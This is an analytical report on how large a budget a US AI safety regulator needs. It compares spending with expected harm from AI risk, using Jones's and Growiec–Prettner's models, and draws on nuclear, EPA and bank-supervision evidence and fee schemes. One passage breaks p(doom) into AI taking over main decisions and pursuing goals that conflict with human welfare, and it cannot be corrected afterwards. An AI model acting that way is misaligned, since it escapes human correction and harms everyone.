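| One future generation also counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of up to 10%, only people alive now count | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it. In the model, optimal spending falls to zero if the baseline risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or if either the avoidable share or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth as large. Spending nothing can therefore be best even when a catastrophe is likely and terrible, if nobody knows how to prevent it.

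The large percentages are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life. According to Jones's slides from August 2025, spending a year's GDP in the baseline cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. The first dollar spent returns more than the average one, but still only about 41 cents. On these figures, spending nothing would be best, yet the model's optimal spending is more than a year and a half of GDP over the decade.

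The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. It measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life as a multiple of one year's consumption, so it overvalues each life by a factor of about ten. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are probably much too high. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

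With consistent units, the 1.8 per cent is a total to spread over the whole period of danger. Over ten years, it comes to 0.18 per cent of consumption a year, or about $34 billion for the United States. That figure is still 3,400 times CAISSI's budget, but it depends on the assumed effectiveness of 0.01, which is higher than the baseline model implies at that level of spending. At a higher risk of 5 per cent, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the first dollar spent would return about $2. It would break even at a risk of just under 2.5 per cent.

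Jones's comparison with Covid-19 does not depend on the model. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those it threatened, and he thinks the risk from AI is at least as large. He acknowledges that nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount. Much of that cost also came from people staying at home, which reliably reduced infections, whereas there is no comparably well-tested way to reduce the risk from AI.

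### Why these sums are not budgets for a regulator

The spending in Jones's model includes everything that anyone does to reduce the risk, such as a company employing safety researchers or losing income by delaying a dangerous AI model. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1 per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and suggested a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. A regulator could bring about much of this spending without paying for it from its own budget, by requiring developers to test their models or hold them back.

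DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times column, compares the 1 per cent with actual spending. It cites an estimate by Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who analysed grant databases, that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. The column calculates that this is 0.03 per cent of what Jones considers justified. That percentage is too high because it divides worldwide spending by a figure for the United States alone. However, grant databases probably miss much of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

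Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what society would pay to remove the risk entirely. P(doom) is a common nickname for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away people's control over their future. They break it into four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than humans arrives ($p_1$), that it takes over the main decisions ($p_2$), that its goals conflict with human welfare ($p_3$), and that an AI with good goals at first later goes wrong and cannot be corrected ($p_4$). Then

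$$p(\text{doom})=p_1p_2p_3+p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4.$$

Setting all four to one half gives about 19 per cent.

They find that a planner acting for everyone would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. This assumes that safe AI would raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year and that the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent. The figure is so large partly because the future being protected is so rich. It also assumes that the risk is removed entirely, which no regulator can guarantee. A budget that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth far less, and their calculation has no term for effectiveness, as Jones's does.

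Their results also depend heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. In the calculation above, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and the planner would accept up to a 45 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for the faster growth. If extra wealth loses its value somewhat faster, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, the limit is 0.28 per cent. Jones found a similar drop in the acceptable risk in an earlier paper, from 33 per cent to 2 per cent or less.

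Growiec and Prettner also argue that society should pay at least 10 per cent of consumption even on the risk estimate of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is negligible. But their calculation uses a risk about 200 times higher than the one in the scenario they match to him. It sets $p_3$ and $p_4$ to 1 per cent each and assumes an AI takeover has already happened, so the risk is about 2 per cent. In the LeCun scenario, a takeover has only a 0.5 per cent chance, which brings the overall risk down to 0.01 per cent.

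### The 37 per cent ceiling from computer security

There is a well-known upper limit on the share of an expected loss worth spending on prevention. It comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, who consider a company protecting a set of data. An attack would succeed with probability $v$ if the company bought no extra security, and $L$ is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks at all. The expected loss is therefore $vL$. Spending $z$ on security lowers the probability of success to $S(z,v)$, and the company chooses $z$ to maximise

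$$[v-S(z,v)]L-z.$$

The company should stop spending on security when another dollar would prevent only one dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of the function $S$, that point always comes before spending reaches $vL/e$, about 37 per cent of the expected loss.

One simple case shows why the limit is well below 100 per cent. Let $S=v/(\alpha z+1)$, where $\alpha$ measures how productive security spending is. Writing $k$ for $\alpha vL$, the best spending as a share of expected loss is

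$$\frac{z^*}{vL}=\frac{\sqrt{k}-1}{k}.$$

This share peaks at 25 per cent, when $k$ is 4. It is small if security is unproductive, because little of it is worth buying, and also if security is very productive, because a small amount removes most of the danger.

In the second family, spending can also be pointless when the data are extremely vulnerable. With a potential loss of $400,000 and one particular level of productivity, Gordon and Loeb find that security is worth buying only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10 and 70 per cent. Above that range, protection costs too much for the small improvement it brings. Spending nothing is sometimes best in Jones's model for the same reason.

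The 37 per cent limit is not a suitable target for an AI regulator. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company is indifferent to risk as long as the average loss is the same, and that extra security has no fixed costs. They also explicitly exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. A government that wants to avoid even a small chance of disaster could reasonably spend more. The limit doesn't always hold for ordinary losses either. *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2006) reported that Jan Willemson challenged it at a workshop that year, showing that relaxing one of the model's conditions could raise optimal spending to as much as 100 per cent of the expected loss.

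For the smaller disaster in the first table, the limit would be about $740 million a year, shared among everyone working to prevent it. For the 1 per cent chance of extinction, it would be $1.25 trillion, or 125,000 times CAISSI's budget. A regulator can be far below the limit and still have as much money as it can usefully spend.

### Harm with and without the regulator

An effective regulator reduces the harm its industry causes, so dividing its budget by the expected harm that remains makes it look overfunded. The better denominator is the expected harm that would occur without the regulator.

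Nuclear power shows how much this matters. Suppose a severe accident at an American reactor would cost $200 billion, roughly in line with official Japanese estimates for the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends about $0.5 billion a year overseeing the 94 American reactors. The yearly accident probabilities in the table are assumptions.

| Yearly chance of a severe accident at each reactor | Expected harm per year | Budget per $1,000 of expected harm |
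|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.19 billion | $2,660 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.9 billion | $266 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $19 billion | $27 |

The first and last rows can both be true if the first describes reactors under today's regulation and the last describes the same reactors without a regulator. In that case, the commission prevents almost $19 billion of harm a year for $0.5 billion. An analyst looking only at the first row would see the commission spending more than twice the average yearly cost of the accidents it is meant to prevent, and might recommend cutting its budget.

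The figure without regulation is much harder to estimate, because nobody runs a large fleet of unregulated reactors. The world's commercial reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two very large releases of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. But those plants had regulators too, and no American power plant uses Chernobyl's design. American owners would also have good reasons to prevent accidents without a regulator, since an accident can destroy a plant worth billions of dollars. The estimate should account for what owners, insurers and courts would do anyway. Otherwise, the regulator gets credit for their efforts.

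Thalidomide is a clearer historical example, from drug regulation. In the early 1960s, the FDA withheld approval of the sedative, which caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Very few of them were American. Measured by residual harm, thalidomide was hardly a problem in the United States, but that was mainly because the FDA had refused to approve it.

A full calculation for drugs would also have to count the people who die waiting for a good medicine while the FDA reviews it. Some of the expected harm then comes from regulation itself, so it isn't clear what the denominator should include. Financial crises are very expensive, but there have been too few to separate the effect of supervising large banks from the effects of deposit insurance and central bank lending. Any expected-harm ratio for drugs or large banks would be mostly guesswork, so their cells are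 best left empty.

The harm figures for AI and for these industries measure different things, though comparisons often treat them as the same. No federal agency can stop the release of a dangerous model, so today's risk from AI is close to the risk without a regulator. Accident figures for nuclear plants measure residual harm, which is the harm that remains after decades of regulation. At a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years, CAISSI has 0.3 cents per $1,000 of expected harm. The nuclear commission has about 900,000 times as much on the first row of the table and 9,000 times as much on the last, so using residual harm for nuclear power would exaggerate the gap a hundredfold.

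Survey estimates of AI risk don't fully solve this problem. When researchers estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction, they usually factor in what they expect governments to do about it. Someone who expects strict regulation may therefore give a low number. If a government used that number to argue against regulation, it would remove the reason the number was low. For this purpose, surveys should ask for two probabilities, one with the expected oversight and one without it.

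### Ranking risks at the Environmental Protection Agency

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared its effort with the risks it was responsible for in *Unfinished Business* (1987). About 75 of its managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems, from indoor radon to oil spills. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as spoiled scenery or damaged buildings. They relied heavily on their own judgement because data were missing for many problems.

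The agency's effort did not match the rankings well. Radon in homes, indoor air pollution and the thinning of the ozone layer were relatively high risks but received little effort. Hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks received a lot of effort, although the participants ranked their risks medium or low. The agency's priorities were closer to the public's concerns than to its own experts' estimates, partly because Congress had written those concerns into law.

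The participants had ranked the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already spending heavily on it. The EPA acknowledged this and did not present the rankings as a list of priorities. The rankings also left out, by design, the cost of reducing each risk, and a large risk that nobody can reduce deserves less money than a smaller one with a cheap remedy. For both reasons, the rankings do not justify moving money from waste sites to radon until budgets match risks. The agency's Science Advisory Board reviewed the work in 1990 and recommended concentrating on opportunities for the greatest reduction in risk, which is closer to Jones's rule than to a ranking by size.

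Other objections were about fairness and who should decide. People generally object more to risks imposed by others than to risks they choose, and a death total doesn't distinguish between the two. The law scholar Donald Hornstein argued in 1992 that comparing risks by their expected losses also hides how unequally they fall. A family living beside a waste dump has a strong claim to protection even if few people live near dumps. Similar questions arise with AI, where fraud harms identifiable people today and extinction might harm everyone later. The EPA's participants never merged their four rankings into one because they had no agreed way to trade a cancer case against a damaged wetland, and calculating expected harm in dollars requires making such trades.

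### Dividing by a disputed probability

Estimates of the risk from AI vary far more than estimates for established industries. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, published in 2024, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events, gave 0.38 per cent. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

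The table spreads each risk evenly over the 74 years to 2100 and counts only American lives. The individuals' estimates come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, so they are not a representative sample. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the last row, is a writer who has long argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

| Estimate | Risk | Expected harm per year | CAISSI budget per $1,000 |
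|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | under $4.6 billion | over $2 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | $175 billion | 6 cents |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | about 3% | $1.4 trillion | 0.7 cents |
| AI researchers, lower median | 5% | $2.3 trillion | 0.4 cents |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | $9.2 trillion | 0.1 cents |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | over $43 trillion | 0.02 cents |

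The ratio changes by a factor of more than 9,000 from the top row to the bottom row. The estimates also aren't fully comparable, since some are for extinction and others include a permanent loss of human control. The researchers' survey did not tie its main question to 2100, so that row is especially rough.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Neither method works for extinction by AI, which has no past cases and no agreed theory. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and a good record of predicting elections is weak evidence that someone can predict an event that has never happened. Forecasters also have poor incentives. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning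 that Metaculus users can safely predict survival, because nobody will be alive to lose points if they are wrong.

This is a convincing case against quoting any one row as the true ratio. More discussion may not help much, because experts disagree about more than the numbers. Growiec and Prettner cite research that found two camps among AI experts, one seeing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they can't control. The research attributed part of the disagreement to how familiar the experts were with the main safety arguments.

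Even a wide range of estimates can be enough to choose between two options. Suppose Congress could spend $90 million a year either on raising CAISSI's budget to the $100 million that Jay Obernolte hoped for, or on an established safety programme that reliably prevents $500 million of harm a year. Assume that the larger CAISSI would remove 1 per cent of the extinction risk from AI. CAISSI is then the better choice if that risk causes more than $50 billion of expected harm a year. Every estimate in the table except LeCun's is above that level, so someone who puts the risk at 0.38 per cent should make the same choice as someone who puts it at 95 per cent.

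That agreement depends on the assumption that CAISSI would remove 1 per cent of the risk. If it would remove only 0.1 per cent, the threshold rises to $500 billion and the superforecasters would no longer choose CAISSI. At 0.01 per cent, the threshold is $5 trillion and only Bengio and Yudkowsky would still choose it. Nobody has measured how much of the risk government testing removes, and the surveys above did not include that question.

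## What supervisory work follows: evidence from hours and fees

Dividing a regulator's budget by industry revenue assumes that a firm with twice the revenue takes twice as much work to oversee, while dividing by the number of firms assumes that it takes no extra work. Bank supervision is a good place to test both assumptions because Federal Reserve supervisors record the hours they spend on each bank. The fees that regulators charge are less reliable evidence, since they depend partly on what lawmakers think is fair, but they exist for many more industries.

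### Hours and bank size

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, matched supervisors' weekly time records to banks' accounts and confidential safety ratings. Their data cover 1998 to 2014 and include about 770 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $1 billion in assets. Supervisors spent an average of 6,868 hours a year on each bank with $10 billion or more in assets and 314 hours on each smaller one. At 1,900 hours a year for a full-time supervisor, that is 3.6 people for a large bank and a sixth of a person for a small one.

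To measure how hours change with size, they estimated an equation of the form

$$\log(\text{hours})=a+b\,\log(\text{assets})+\text{effect of rating}+\text{error}.$$

Here $b$ is the size elasticity, the percentage rise in supervisory work that goes with a one per cent rise in a firm's size. If $b$ is 1, hours rise in proportion to assets, and if it is 0, a large bank gets no more hours than a small one.

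An early version of the study put $b$ at 0.62, according to Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend's presentation *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016). At that value, doubling a bank's assets increases supervisory hours by 54 per cent, since $2^{0.62}$ is about 1.54. A 2016 post of the same title on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, mistakenly gives the increase as 62 per cent by treating the exponent as the percentage increase.

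The 2021 version has a much higher elasticity of 0.96, so hours rise almost in proportion to assets. The figure drops to 0.82 once the equation allows for a jump in hours at $10 billion, where stricter supervision begins. It drops again, to between 0.58 and 0.64, in equations that also account for how often each bank is examined. Different controls may therefore explain much of the gap between the earlier estimate of 0.62 and 0.96, although the 2021 paper doesn't discuss the earlier estimate.

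The estimates that leave out examination frequency are better for predicting a regulator's total hours, because larger banks have more examinations as a result of their size, and those examinations add hours. But an elasticity of 0.96 may be too high for the very largest banks. Banks with assets above $10 billion had on average 55 times the assets of the smaller banks and 22 times the hours, which implies an elasticity of about 0.77. A few of the largest banks dominate those averages, and they seem to get fewer hours per dollar of assets than the typical large bank.

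### Work needed and work done

Recorded hours reflect both how hard a bank is to supervise and how much supervisors worry about it. If a large bank's failure would damage the whole economy, supervisors may watch it more closely than they would need to just to keep it as safe as a small bank.

Eisenbach and colleagues separate the two with a model in which supervisors divide a fixed number of hours among banks to reduce the chance that any of them gets into trouble. They estimate how many more hours a larger bank needs than a smaller one to have the same chance of trouble, and then infer from the recorded hours how much weight supervisors put on large banks.

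| Definition of trouble in the following year | Elasticity of hours needed | Elasticity of supervisors' concern |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, or one of the two worst ratings | 0.52 | 1.18 |
| Failure | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Very low profits | 0.76 | 1.00 |

In the first row, a bank with twice the assets needs 43 per cent more hours for the same level of safety. Supervisors give it nearly twice the hours because they care more than twice as much about it getting into trouble. The elasticity of hours needed is clearly below 1 on the first two definitions, but for low profits the estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1. The published article, *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2022), also reports large economies of scale.

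Hours needed are a better basis for a capacity ratio when the question is whether a regulator can get through its work. The three estimates average 0.63, so the early figure of 0.62 is still reasonable here, though it came from a different calculation. Someone who thinks a regulator should give extra attention to firms that could do enormous damage has a good argument for using 0.96.

### How much work risky banks create

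Supervisors rate banks from 1 (safest) to 5. The table compares the supervisory hours a bank receives with those received by a bank of the same size rated 1.

| Rating | 2016 estimate | 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 6.4 |

On the 2021 figures, a bank whose rating slips from 1 to 3 creates as much extra work as one that becomes almost four times as large. An industry's supervisory workload can therefore multiply within a year or two while its revenue and number of firms stay the same. The need for supervision may exceed these hours, because supervisors respond to risk about 30 per cent less than they would if they gave every bank's chance of trouble equal weight.

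This happened in the financial crisis. By 2010, almost a third of banks had a rating of 3 or worse, and the Fed had also taken on new firms such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Its supervisory staff grew by about half after the crisis, but only gradually. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that supervisors' time was over 50 per cent scarcer in 2009 than in 2006, measured by the benefit of one more hour, and that the shortage lasted until 2014. Large banks received about 90 per cent more hours after 2008, some of them taken from small banks, whose hours fell by more than 20 per cent. If the Fed had been staffed at its 2014 level in 2007, banks would have been about 10 per cent less likely to get into trouble over the following years.

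The shortage also limits what we can infer from the time records, which show only how supervisors divided the hours they had. If the Fed had employed half as many people and halved the hours spent on every bank, the size elasticity would have been the same. The elasticity helps compare firms or industries, but it can't show how large the total budget should be.

### What the extra hours achieve

If supervision made no difference, there would be little reason to match a regulator's budget to its workload. Supervisors often have private information about which banks are in trouble and spend more time on them, much as doctors spend more time with sicker patients. This can hide any benefit of supervision in a simple comparison, where banks that receive more hours are just as likely to get into trouble the following year as other banks with the same size and rating.

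Eisenbach and colleagues get around this by looking for differences in hours that have nothing to do with a bank's own condition. They use three:

- **Busy neighbours:** each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks has its own staff, so a bank gets fewer hours when other banks in its district need more.
- **Local rank:** the largest banks in a district get extra attention, even if they would be unremarkable in another district.
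- **Examination years:** small, simple banks with good ratings need an examination only every second year, so their hours rise and fall on a schedule.

Using all three, they report that a 100 per cent increase in hours cuts the chance of failure or a very bad rating by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 per cent. This slightly overstates the result, because the estimate is for an increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of hours, which is a 2.7-fold increase in hours. For a doubling, the reduction is about 1.6 points, close to a third of the average risk.

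*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020), a companion study, uses only local rank, comparing the top banks in each district with similar banks that ranked lower elsewhere. According to Liberty Street Economics, the five largest banks in a district receive 15 to 50 per cent more supervisory hours than others of their size. The top banks had safer loans, less volatile results and smaller losses of performance when their industry did badly, without growing more slowly or making lower profits. A later Liberty Street Economics post reports that the benefits are small in normal times and appear mainly in downturns, when closely supervised banks have steadier earnings and fewer problem loans. A regulator could therefore look overstaffed for years before the extra staff proved useful.

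Eisenbach and colleagues also roughly estimate whether more supervision would pay for itself. The Fed spent $1.6 billion on supervision and regulation in 2017, so spending 1 per cent more would cost $16 million, or $47 million if two other bank regulators did the same. They put the benefit at about $270 million a year in avoided bankruptcy costs. That is probably too high, because it applies the average fall in the chance of failure to every dollar of bank assets, and large banks hold most of the assets but fail less often. In their simulation of earlier hiring, weighting banks by size roughly halved the fall in failures. Halving the benefit to match leaves about $135 million, still well above the cost.

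(The $1.6 billion is also higher than the round $1 billion used for Federal Reserve supervision in the revenue comparison. Using it would raise that ratio from $1 to $1.60 per $1,000 of bank revenue, which would put large banks level with the combined American and British AI institutes.)

### A workload formula

The size elasticity makes it possible to estimate an industry's workload from the sizes of its firms. If firm $i$ has size $s_i$, then

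$$W=\sum_i s_i^{\,b}.$$

When $b$ is 0, every firm counts as 1 and $W$ is the number of firms. When $b$ is 1 and revenue measures size, $W$ is total revenue. The two common denominators are therefore ends of one scale, and the bank evidence falls between them.

For $n$ firms of equal size with total size $S$, each has size $S/n$, so

$$W=n\left(\frac{S}{n}\right)^{b}=n^{1-b}S^{b}.$$

Suppose an industry consolidates from 100 equal firms to five while its total size stays the same. The workload changes by a factor of $(5/100)^{1-b}$. With $b$ at 0.62, that factor is 0.32, so the regulator has about two thirds less work, although its budget per dollar of revenue is unchanged.

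| Size elasticity | Extra work when a firm doubles in size | Fall in work from 100 firms to 5, same total size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (number of firms) | 0% | 95% |
| 0.52 (hours needed, lowest estimate) | 43% | 76% |
| 0.62 (2016 estimate of hours spent) | 54% | 68% |
| 0.76 (hours needed, highest estimate) | 69% | 51% |
| 0.96 (2021 estimate of hours spent) | 95% | 11% |
| 1 (total revenue) | 100% | 0% |

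Dividing a budget $B$ by this workload gives

$$\frac{B}{W}=\left(\frac{B}{n}\right)^{1-b}\left(\frac{B}{S}\right)^{b}.$$

This is a weighted geometric average of the budget per firm and the budget per dollar of revenue. Anyone who has both ratios can combine them without more data, as long as the firms are roughly equal in size.

The formula can also be applied to the invented example from the start, in which Industry A had five firms, $200 billion of revenue and a regulator with $100 million, while Industry B had 1,000 firms, $10 billion of revenue and a regulator with $50 million. A's regulator is 2.3 times better funded for its workload if the elasticity is 0.62, but B's is about seven times better funded if it is 0.96. The ranking changes at an elasticity of about 0.72, which is inside the range of the bank estimates. For two industries as different as these, the best available evidence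 doesn't show which regulator is worse off.

Unequal firms create a little less work than the equal-firm formula implies. If one of five firms has a size of 80 and the others have 5 each, the workload with an exponent of 0.62 is 19 per cent lower than if each had 20. For an industry with only a few firms, the original sum is easy enough to use instead.

Risk can be added by multiplying each firm's term by a factor $m_i$, such as 3.7 for a bank rated 3:

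$$W=\sum_i m_i\,s_i^{\,b}.$$

No public body gives AI developers safety ratings of this kind, so the values of $m_i$ for AI would be guesses. These values could easily matter more than $b$. A developer whose rating went from the equivalent of a 1 to a 4 would create 5.4 times as much work. At an elasticity of 0.62, its revenue would have to grow 15-fold to have the same effect.

### Carrying the estimate from banks to AI

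OpenAI has grown 25-fold since 2023, and CAISSI's budget would have to reach $250 million to grow in proportion. If these elasticities applied to AI companies, the supervisory work would grow only 7.4-fold with an elasticity of 0.62, and the budget would need to be $74 million. With an elasticity of 0.96, it would need to be $220 million.

The main reason not to rely on either figure is that the bank studies measure size by assets. A bank with twice the assets has roughly twice as many loans and securities for supervisors to examine. But an AI developer can double its revenue without releasing another model, so for an office that tests models, the elasticity with respect to revenue is probably much closer to 0 than to 0.62. The elasticity could be higher for the year-round supervision that Wills proposes, because a developer with more staff, experiments and internal uses of AI has more for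 an official to follow.

The estimates also compare large and small banks at a given time, so they don't show what happens when a single firm grows 25-fold in three years. Hours can also change for reasons unrelated to size. After 2008, when the Fed's rules and priorities changed, hours at large banks rose by 90 per cent, even after allowing for size and rating. A new law could change CAISSI's workload just as abruptly.

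Hours also vary widely between individual firms. Size, rating and year together explain only half of the variation in the logarithm of hours, and the equation's prediction for a typical bank is too high or too low by a factor of about four. Many of these errors cancel out over hundreds of banks, but they might not with five AI developers.

The records leave out hours that supervisors didn't assign to a particular bank, so they miss much of the shared work. This gap matters more for an agency that still has to invent its tests than for one with established examination methods. The elasticity doesn't apply to shared work, so an agency has to budget for that work from a list of tasks, as in IFP's estimate.

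Judging from the bank evidence, AI oversight work probably grows more slowly than the industry's revenue, so a falling ratio of budget to revenue is weak evidence of a growing shortage. The bank evidence doesn't provide a figure suitable for a budget request.

### What bank regulators charge for

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, pays for its work with fees on those banks. The law lets it consider a bank's activities, its condition, and the amount and type of its assets in setting them, according to the OCC's *Calendar Year 2026 Fees and Assessments Structure*. In practice the fee depends mainly on assets, and the rate falls as a bank gets larger. The OCC has attributed the falling rate to economies of scale in supervision.

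The fees in the table follow from the 2014 schedule that Eisenbach and colleagues reproduce.

| Bank's assets | Yearly fee | Fee per $1 million of assets |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.24 million | $242 |
| $10 billion | $1.5 million | $153 |
| $100 billion | $8.7 million | $87 |
| $1,000 billion | $67.9 million | $68 |

Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the fees have a size elasticity of 0.70 across all national banks, most of which are small. But the fees of the largest banks rise almost in proportion to their size, because the rate on each extra dollar of assets hardly falls above $40 billion. Between $100 billion and $1,000 billion of assets, the fee rises 7.8-fold, an elasticity of 0.89.

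The OCC's fees rise with risk much less than the Fed's supervisory hours do. A bank rated 3 pays a surcharge of 50 per cent, and one rated 4 or 5 pays 100 per cent, but the Fed spends 3.7 to 6.4 times as many hours on such banks as on the safest ones. Since 2014 the surcharge has applied only to the part of the fee due on the first $40 billion of assets, so a trillion-dollar bank rated 4 pays only about 7 per cent more than a safe one of the same size. If the OCC's costs resemble the Fed's, safe banks are paying for much of the supervision of risky ones.

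Fees can also change when the banks haven't. The OCC cut its rates from September 2025 by 30 per cent on assets up to $40 billion and by 22 per cent on assets above that (OCC, 2025), and it kept the lower rates for 2026 (OCC, *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments*, 2025). ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the cut was the fifth since 2017. An analyst who measured workload by fee income would conclude that supervising the same banks took about a quarter less work after the cut.

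The OCC charges by the hour for special examinations, which comes closest to billing for the work itself. ABA Banking Journal reported that the OCC cut the rate from $176 to $137. At the lower rate, a full-time examiner's 1,900 hours a year come to about $260,000, compared with the $350,000 that IFP estimates for a technical post at CAISSI.

### Fees for reactors, drugs and online platforms

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges every operating power reactor the same annual fee, roughly $5 million, however much electricity it produces. This amounts to assuming that the work of supervising a reactor doesn't increase with its output (an elasticity of 0). The commission also bills about $300 an hour for licensing and inspection work on a particular plant, so a plant with problems pays more. But the flat fee isn't independent evidence that each reactor creates $5 million of work, because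 Congress requires the commission to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. If several reactors close, the owners of the rest must cover more of the shared costs.

Drug companies pay the FDA two kinds of fee. Applying to sell a new drug costs more than $4 million if the application includes clinical data, and half as much if it doesn't. Companies also pay a yearly programme fee of about $400,000 for each approved prescription product, up to five products per application. The application fee is tied to the work of reviewing a drug, while the programme fee gives the agency a steadier income. Congress set the programme fee to raise about 80 per cent of the fee revenue. Most of the money therefore comes from companies with products already on sale, even though new applications create much of the work.

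For AI, the equivalents would be a fee for each model a developer submits and a yearly fee for each model in use. A submission fee would match CAISSI's testing work better than any charge on revenue, but it would give developers a reason to submit fewer models while testing is voluntary.

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the European Commission divides the cost of supervising the largest platforms among them mainly according to their average monthly users in the EU. The law caps each company's fee at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income in the previous year. A company that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, however many users it has, and the profitable platforms pay more to cover its share.

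In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees that the Commission had set for Meta and TikTok. The court objected to the kind of legal act the Commission had used to set out its method for counting users, not to basing fees on user numbers. It kept the fees in force temporarily so that the Commission could adopt the method in the right kind of act.

A cap based on income would work badly for AI developers. A company with losses like Anthropic's in 2025 would pay nothing the following year. Even if every developer were profitable, their combined profits would have to reach $20 billion for a 0.05 per cent cap to allow fees equal to CAISSI's $10 million budget.

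### Fees in the federal AI draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a congressional discussion draft from June 2026, would write CAISSI into law and let it charge fees. It would also authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, five times the amount in Obernolte's narrower bill, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

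The centre could also collect fees from large frontier developers and from the independent auditors it would license to check them. The thresholds for a large developer match those in California's SB 53, including $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers, with revenue between $50 million and $500 million, would have to publish safety reports and report serious incidents but would not pay fees.

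The draft requires fees to be reasonable and no higher than the centre's costs, but it lets the director decide how to divide them. That choice would matter a great deal, as the table shows for five invented developers sharing a $100 million bill.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Equal fees (elasticity 0) | Fees at elasticity 0.62 | Fees in proportion to revenue (elasticity 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $20 million | $33.5 million | $40 million |
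| $30 billion | $20 million | $28.0 million | $30 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $21.8 million | $20 million |
| $9 billion | $20 million | $13.3 million | $9 million |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $3.4 million | $1 million |

Equal fees would take 2 per cent of the smallest developer's revenue and 0.05 per cent of the largest's. That would give a company near the $500 million threshold a strong incentive to stay below it. Fees proportional to revenue avoid that problem, but the largest developer would probably pay for more work than it creates.

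Much of the work in the draft depends on the number of auditors and incidents rather than on developers' revenue. The centre would license auditors, read their reports, and review every incident that a developer reported, so twice as many auditors or incidents would mean roughly twice as much of that work. Many of its other duties, such as drawing up a list of occupations for AI training, don't depend on the number or size of developers. The draft would still allow fees to cover the cost of all 27 duties it lists. It would be easier to defend charging developers only for audits, incident reviews and model testing, and having Congress pay for the rest.

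The fees would go into a separate Treasury account that the centre could spend from without a further vote. That would give the centre some protection when Congress is late with its spending bills, as it was in 2026. The protection might not last long, because the section that creates the centre and lets it charge fees would expire three years after the bill became law.

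## Putting the ratios side by side and choosing

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with usable figures for both revenue and research spending, so a table that keeps the same AI companies in every column has to use those two. Together they had about $60 billion of revenue in the year to September 2026 and are spending about $37 billion on research in 2026. Because CAISSI also tests other companies' models, dividing its whole $10 million by these two companies' figures makes all its ratios somewhat too high, by the same proportion.

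The eight largest American banking groups together have roughly $600 billion in yearly revenue. The Federal Reserve spends between $60 million and $1 billion a year supervising them. The lower figure covers only the staff assigned to each bank, and the upper figure is the cost of its whole supervision programme. The numbers in brackets are multiples of CAISSI's ratio.

| Body | Budget per $1,000 of revenue | Budget per $1,000 of research | Budget per firm |
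|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $0.17 | $0.27 | $5 million |
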